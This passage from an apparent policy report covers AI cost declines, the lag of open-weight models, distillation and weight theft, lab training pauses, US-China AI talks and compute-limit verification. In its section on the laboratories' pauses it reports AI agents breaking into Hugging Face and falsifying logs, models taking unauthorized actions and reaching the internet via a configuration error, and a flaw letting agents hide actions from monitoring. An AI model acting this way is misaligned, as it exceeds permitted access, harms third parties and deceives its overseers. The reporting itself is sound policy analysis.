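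Part of the fall came from competition between suppliers and from cheaper chips. To exclude these effects, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which many companies can offer, and adjusted for hardware prices. This left a threefold yearly gain from algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that this is close to two other well-known estimates, and that all three imply computing needs halve every six to eight months. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running models, while Epoch AI's matching estimate is about training them.

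Other price studies give very different answers. According to Stanford figures cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, or about nineteenfold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds a much slower fall from January 2025 to July 2026. The posted prices of individual models fell by only about 7 per cent a year, while the price per token, adjusted for quality, fell by around 40 per cent a year.

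The slow result probably reflects prices across the market, while Gundlach and colleagues' main result tracks the cheapest models at each level of performance. When they included every model in their data, the fall was almost half as large. A business may pay more for speed or reliability, but a newcomer with little money will look for the cheapest model that works, so the faster rates are more relevant here.

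AISI found a similar pattern in cyber tasks. On tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from about four months later, cost $6.12. The gap was much larger between Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $0.28, on tasks that both could handle. However, DeepSeek V4-Pro did much worse on long attacks.

The newest capabilities have not become cheap in the same way. Gundlach and colleagues found that the typical cost of running a test had stayed flat or risen, because people wanted results from larger models that reason for longer. Running some models on a standard programming test cost thousands of dollars.

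### How far behind are open-weight models?

A closed model can become cheaper while its developer still restricts who uses it, but once an open-weight model with the same capability is released, nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded.

| Measured by | Type of ability | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
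| AISI, most of 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The October 2026 figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which tracks the gap over time. That figure may mean that closed models have pulled ahead again in cyber work, or only that Epoch AI's tests differ from AISI's. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had measured, and AISI warned that its 4-to-7-month figure didn't predict how soon open models would match them. By August, the open-weight Kimi K3 had completed The Last Ones, though not reliably.

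These estimates probably understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have trained on, and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as the public ones suggest. A measured lag of four months might therefore be seven or eight.

A short lag can also leave a large gap in ability. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But yaroslavvb (2026) notes in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the best closed model had already reached 60. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

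Even a weaker model can be dangerous if defenders are slow. Makers of open-source software often publish a security fix before users receive it in an update. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Unlike most victims of EternalBlue, Firefox users could not yet have installed the fixes.

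The strongest open models still need several data-centre chips, but smaller ones can run on a single gaming graphics card. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that these smaller models matched the performance frontier models had reached a year earlier or less. According to a copy of the analysis on Longterm Wiki, the lag is 6 to 12 months for a card costing under $2,500, but it may be longer in practice because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. Once a capability runs on such a card, an individual can afford it, and a cloud company can no longer prevent its use by refusing to rent out machines.

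### Copying instead of building

The estimates of training cost assume that a newcomer trains its model from scratch. It can often spend less by using distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one, so the new model doesn't have to learn everything from raw text. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97 per cent of the original model's ability and took only about 3 per cent as much computing power to train.

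If distillation worked as well for the $100 million capability, a copy would immediately cost $3 million to build. With costs falling threefold each year, that would drop to $1 million after one year instead of 4.2 years. This estimate is optimistic because DistilBERT was a small 2019 model with fairly narrow abilities, and a copy may do well on benchmarks without matching the original at difficult work. Adding this saving to MIRI's faster rates could also count distillation twice, because some of the efficient models in that data may already owe part of their efficiency to it.

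Distillation requires access to the stronger model's answers, so that model's owner has some control over it. The owner can keep the model private, or it can limit how much each customer uses and ban suspicious accounts. Limits and bans are unreliable when millions of people use the model legitimately. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, but it didn't publish enough for outsiders to judge how much distillation had contributed to DeepSeek's success.

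A thief who takes a model's parameters, also called its weights, gets the original instead of an imitation, without paying to build it. Pilz and colleagues mention competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. Parameters can also get out through carelessness or deliberate leaks. Meta gave selected researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted the parameters online.

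A thief gets the model as it was on the day of the theft. The owner keeps improving its version, and the thief may lack the staff to do the same. But a stolen model could be enough for an attacker who needs only a fixed level of ability, and the thief can remove its safeguards. If a state already has chips, theft could cut its lag from months or years to almost nothing.

### What keeps the newest models out of reach

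The cost of entering frontier AI development is still rising. Woodward and Rogoyski expect single training runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and cite projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model late that year. They treat a cluster of 100,000 chips as the normal unit for frontier work in 2026. Such a cluster costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity. A newcomer with the money must still find chips and a grid connection, and may have to wait behind the largest companies because Nvidia already has more orders than it can fill. Shortages could also raise the price of renting chips for a while, even as better algorithms reduce the number of chips each task needs.

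Some companies also restrict access to their most capable models, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, or put safeguards on the public versions, as OpenAI does. Developers choose this restraint and force it on would-be attackers who have no equally good alternative. Limited release also makes distillation harder, since fewer people can collect the model's answers.

AISI describes the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have anything comparable. How long this lasts depends on the least restrictive developer, because once one company publishes the parameters of an equally capable model, other companies' safeguards no longer restrict access to that level of ability. AISI reports that the safeguards on recent open models hardly hindered its tests.

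### One copy is not a fleet

An actor that can run one copy of a powerful model may not be able to use it widely. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of $168 and 15 hours to attack the Zero Energy network. At that rate, attacking a million similar networks would cost $168 million, and finishing within 30 days would require about 21,000 agents running at once. If each copy of the model needed ten chips and could serve ten agents at once, the attacker would need about 21,000 chips.

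Monitoring every citizen's messages would face the same kind of limit, but that limit weakens as prices fall. If prices fell by a factor of three each year, the $168 million campaign would cost less than $2 million after 4.2 years, although by then many of its targets should have better defences.

Pilz and colleagues suggest that even after others have equally good models, a large company can use its extra computing power defensively, running more copies or running them faster to find flaws before attackers do. This works only if defenders can act on what they find. A better model can help repair software, but even a very capable model for predicting proteins might not find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker one.

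## Can agreements or controls on chips preserve restraint?

The few companies at the frontier could choose to slow down while other developers are catching up. OpenAI and Anthropic did so in 2026, though their slowdowns lasted only weeks and affected only part of their work.

### The laboratories' pauses

In July 2026, during what was meant to be a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that the agents also falsified logs to hide what they had done.

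OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters until it had safer arrangements. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards success, on the models it was preparing for release. On 7 August OpenAI found that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its coming model Astra, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Its safety framework then required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official said OpenAI had told the government about the delay voluntarily.

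Anthropic's models had also got into real computer systems. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes three such incidents to an outside contractor's test environment that mistakenly gave the models internet access. In a separate test, AISI deliberately connected Claude Mythos 5 to the internet, and the model took unauthorised actions. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models, along with the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning. Most of that training had resumed by the start of September.

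That month an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company stopped again. This pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

| Company | What it paused | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
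| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, to 1 October |

The date the largest run restarted comes from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which adds that the company was still holding back some smaller experiments.

These pauses slowed some research. OpenAI said its new security rules had delayed frontier research, and it estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power a monitored task needs, so a company with a fixed number of chips could do about 17 per cent less of that work. But much other research continued during the pauses, and by December OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into AISI's hardest test network on every attempt.

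The companies also had selfish reasons to stop and repair their test environments, since a developer whose agents attack other businesses may face lawsuits and lose customers. The pauses are better evidence that companies will stop to fix a specific failure than that they will give up a capability because it might be dangerous.

### A pause that depends on being ahead

Anthropic had already made a longer pause less likely. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets safety conditions for its own work, used to commit the company to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

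A reasonable argument for this condition is that if a careful company stops alone while a careless one is close behind, the careless one reaches the dangerous capability first. A company that is a year ahead could stop for six months and still be in front. But if two companies are a week apart and each will pause only when it has a significant lead, neither will pause, even if each would like both of them to stop for six months.

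Under a rule like this, restraint depends on how far the leader is ahead of the next company. Having only a few companies doesn't help if they are equally advanced. Cheaper training and distillation can therefore end voluntary restraint by helping other companies catch up, even if the leader's views about safety stay the same.

The summer's pauses were short enough to avoid this problem. AISI found that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months in cyber work, and two weeks is about a tenth of that. OpenAI and Anthropic are much closer to each other, yet each accepted a delay without a promise from the other. Neither has yet had to choose between pausing for many months and keeping its place at the frontier.

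### Calls to set the pace together

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed a way around this problem. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, companies to coordinate how fast they advance, and governments to cooperate internationally. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Coordination is harder to arrange because American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, so companies would probably want the government's permission first.

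Outside evaluators can find flaws a company has missed. METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot project and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the evaluators had not verified the repairs. The evaluators also had no power to stop OpenAI's training.

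On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on AI. The Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves, with internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force and sets no limit on the pace of development.

Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that Trump asked American companies not to slow down, so that the country would stay ahead of China. In November he rejected "any form of globalist regulation", though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* also quotes him saying that the technology needs watching. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argues that an American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

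A slowdown by the leading developers could also leave defenders with less time to repair their software before open-weight models catch up. If open-weight models are six months behind and the leaders stop for three months while the open developers continue, that time could fall to three months. It would fall by less if the open developers depend partly on copying the leaders, because then they would slow down too.

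Other critics think the companies have promised too little. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people might lose control of systems far more capable than themselves. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, responded by urging Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, but Congress has done neither.

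### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk, but more about accidents and military command than about the pace of AI development. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes a first AI dialogue in September, although officials had also met about AI in Geneva in 2024. After the September summit in Washington, the White House announced a continuing "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the White House's preferred name for AI in general. Bessent suggested that the talks could cover agents nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. China welcomed the dialogue but wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing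 AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the incident channel can work, each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree which of these are serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the September results might be near the most the two countries could agree on, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

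In November Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This would extend a statement from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that the new understanding appears in no written statement from the talks and that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

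The wording is loose enough that an officer who spends 20 seconds checking a name from a list of targets counts as human involvement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless the two sides define which decisions people must make. The understanding also places no limit on how much computing power either military uses.

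### Why some arms control lasted

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre studied earlier attempts to restrict weapons. They separate whether states want a restriction from whether they can make it work. A restriction appeals more to states when a weapon seems horrible or destabilising, and less when it seems useful in war. To make it work, states need a clear line between what is allowed and what isn't, the ability to comply, and a way to check on one another. Success also depends on how many countries must cooperate.

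Simple prohibitions have tended to last longer than complicated permissions. In the Second World War, the main powers in Europe did not use poison gas on the battlefield, although they had large stocks of it, but early limits on bombing cities broke down within a year. Gas was easy to recognise and a poor way to win battles. A bomber aiming at a factory at night could easily hit nearby houses, and the other side could not tell an accident from a change of policy.

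By these standards, a ban on military AI as a whole looks hopeless. Armies find AI useful for everything from logistics to guiding missiles, and nobody can clearly define what counts as military AI. A drone that chooses its own target may look exactly like one under a pilot's control, and a software update can turn one into the other. Limits on large clusters have better prospects because inspectors can count chips, much as the parties to the Washington Treaty could count battleships. Few countries have such clusters, so few would have to agree. But governments want those clusters badly, and strong demand has usually been the hardest obstacle.

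### How could a leader make its restraint believable?

An agreement to share the lead may never come. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask what the United States could do if it seemed likely to get very powerful AI first. Rivals might attack beforehand, fearing that it would use this advantage to end their independence. The United States would then want to convince them that it would restrain its use of the technology, which it could do while still building it at full speed.

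Because promises are easy to break, the paper looks at ways to penalize breaking them. A president could stake the country's reputation on a public commitment, but this wouldn't restrain an aggressive government that valued dominating a rival more than its reputation. If dominance were worth 100 to that government and its reputation were worth 30, it would make the promise, wait until it had the advantage, and break it for a net gain of 70. Spending money now to look sincere works no better, because an aggressive government would also spend it to avoid being attacked.

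Patell and Guest give two reasons why the problem is especially hard with AI. The advantage might be so large that penalties that seem serious today would hardly matter later. The government's aims might also change, because new people take office and power can change those who hold it, so a rival could fully believe today's president and still be afraid.

One of the more promising ideas is for the United States to put up collateral that it would lose if it broke a promise not to attack. It could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them over the internet. If it attacked, the host could seize or destroy them. But the chips would have to be worth more to the United States than what it would gain by attacking, and a country with overwhelming power might take them back.

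The United States could also make it harder for itself to launch an attack. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern how its models behave, or require that Congress be consulted before any first strike. In the more distant future, it could build weapons that work only against an attacker. To trust such a guarantee, a rival would need to know that the United States wasn't hiding more dangerous models elsewhere, which would probably require tracking most of the country's large computing clusters.

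Partial reassurance may be enough to prevent an attack, because rivals will be uncertain about several things. Suppose a rival would lose 100 if America dominated it and 20 by fighting a war certain to prevent that. It attacks only if it thinks the chance of domination is above 20 per cent. If it sees a 50 per cent chance that AI can give such an advantage, a 60 per cent chance that America will get it and an 80 per cent chance that America would use it, the chance of domination is 24 per cent, and it attacks. If American measures reduce the chance that America would use the advantage to 60 per cent, the chance of domination falls to 18 per cent, and the rival waits.

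Some of these measures could backfire. A rival may take a public rule about AI-designed weapons as a sign that such weapons are close. Patell and Guest accept this risk. They conclude that credible restraint is very difficult if everyone is certain that America alone will get the advantage.

### Counting operations and finding chips

A limit on training compute is the simplest technical rule. The total number of operations in a training run is the number of chips times the operations each performs per second times the length of the run in seconds. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a realistic estimate uses perhaps 40 per cent of their top speed. At that rate, 100,000 H100 chips would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

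To check a limit, inspectors need to know where the chips are and what they were used for. Each chip could be given an identity at the factory and entered in a register that records every sale, so inspectors could compare the register with the chips they found in a data centre. To check how chips were used, Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that they regularly save traces of the model they are training. The developer would hand over a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would repeat a few randomly chosen parts to see whether the results matched. A developer that had secretly trained a larger model would be unable to account for some of its chips' time.

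Chips could also report roughly where they are. A trusted computer at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 2,000 kilometres in a hundredth of a second, so if the reply arrives within that time, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres, because the signal has to travel there and back. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it travel faster. The check fails if somebody extracts the key and puts it in another device nearer the trusted computer.

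Location checks would make it harder to smuggle chips into China, but they wouldn't show who was renting a chip in Malaysia or what the customer was doing with it.

### Chips that enforce the rules

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose building inspection into the hardware by sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. It could confirm, for example, that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train, without revealing the data or the method. It could do this for a whole cluster by exchanging encrypted messages with the processors beside the other chips.

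The same device could enforce a rule. Its processor might stop a training run at an agreed limit, or let a model run only on approved chips with its safeguards in place. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. The chip would also stop working unless the processor received an update every few months. The owner might control the rules at first, but a group of governments could later take over and require several members to approve any change.

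This could help with Fearon's problem of private information, because a government could prove that it was keeping an agreement without showing its rival how its models work. It might also let a leader share access. A country could receive a powerful model on sealed chips that it controlled and use it privately, but could not copy the model or remove its safeguards.

Nobody has yet built a complete system secure enough to withstand a government with years to study it and thousands of chips to break open. Petrie and colleagues think some version is feasible but expect early ones to be less secure. They also acknowledge that it would govern only the frontier, and that once war begins it is very hard to stop an army from replacing an approved chip in a drone with another.

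Trust may be an even larger obstacle, because whoever controls the updates can switch off the chips. Beijing reportedly banned the H20 over security concerns even though it had no such feature. Petrie and colleagues would publish the whole design so that every government could inspect it, but each government would also need to verify that the factory had followed it.

Millions of existing chips have no such device. If the world's stock of AI compute tripled every year, these older chips would be only a ninth of the total after two years. But if algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, the older chips could by then do nine times as much useful training as they can today.

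### Why a fixed limit loosens

Better algorithms weaken any limit expressed in operations. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after two years a training run at the limit can produce a model that would have taken nine times as many operations when the limit began. The last column shows how far governments would have to lower a limit of 10^26 operations to keep its effect the same.

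| Years since the limit began | Effective training, threefold gain | Effective training, tenfold gain | Limit needed to offset a threefold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 9 | 100 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 27 | 1,000 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

The United States had to raise its export thresholds for supercomputers because ordinary machines kept reaching them. A limit on training compute would have to fall as algorithms improved, while ordinary machines kept getting more powerful, so it would affect more and more people who had nothing to do with frontier AI. Governments would also have to agree on how fast algorithms were improving, and researchers' estimates of that rate differ greatly.

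A limit might itself slow the improvement, since developers test many new methods in large experiments, but nobody knows by how much. The limit would not restrict the computing power people use to run a model after training, which made a large difference in AISI's hacking tests.

### An international halt

MIRI's technical governance team proposed a much stricter arrangement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). MIRI's leaders expect superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with today's methods, so they want to stop its development until researchers know how to make it safe.

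Under one proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations and monitored those above 10^22. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, probably took about 20 times as many operations as the ban would allow. Owners of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to register it and accept monitoring. The coalition would also track new chips and restrict research into more efficient algorithms. If countries outside the coalition continued the banned work, it could first restrict trade with them and, as a last resort, act to disable their AI facilities.

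The proposal sets the registration threshold as low as 16 chips because it limits training to 10^24 operations. Running at 40 per cent of top speed, 16 H100s would need five years to reach that limit, so a group that avoided registration could not break it quickly. But if training methods became three times as efficient each year, after two years the same chips could produce an equally good model in about 200 days, so the proposal restricts research as well as hardware.

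Sixteen H100s cost roughly half a million dollars, so the rules would reach universities, hospitals and fairly small companies. Sealed chips might let these owners prove what they were doing without exposing patients' records or trade secrets. Restricting research is more intrusive, because researchers can think of better algorithms without using registered equipment. Officials would have to watch what researchers studied and published, and perhaps what they discussed. The American government's failure to suppress the RSA algorithm suggests that restricting research would also be difficult.

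The halt would protect the leading companies, whose existing models would remain among the best because no newcomer could overtake them with a larger training run. Patients and businesses would wait longer for any benefits of better models. If MIRI is right about extinction, these losses are small by comparison, but governments that doubt the danger have little reason to accept them.

The agreement would give great power to the people who ran it. They would decide which projects were safe and who could have an exemption, and could use force against countries that had never agreed to the rules. Smaller states would have to trust that the United States and China were not using the ban to preserve their own lead. The two countries would also have to trust each other, even though each would have more to gain by cheating as compliance improved, because a government that secretly continued after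 everyone else stopped would have no competitors.
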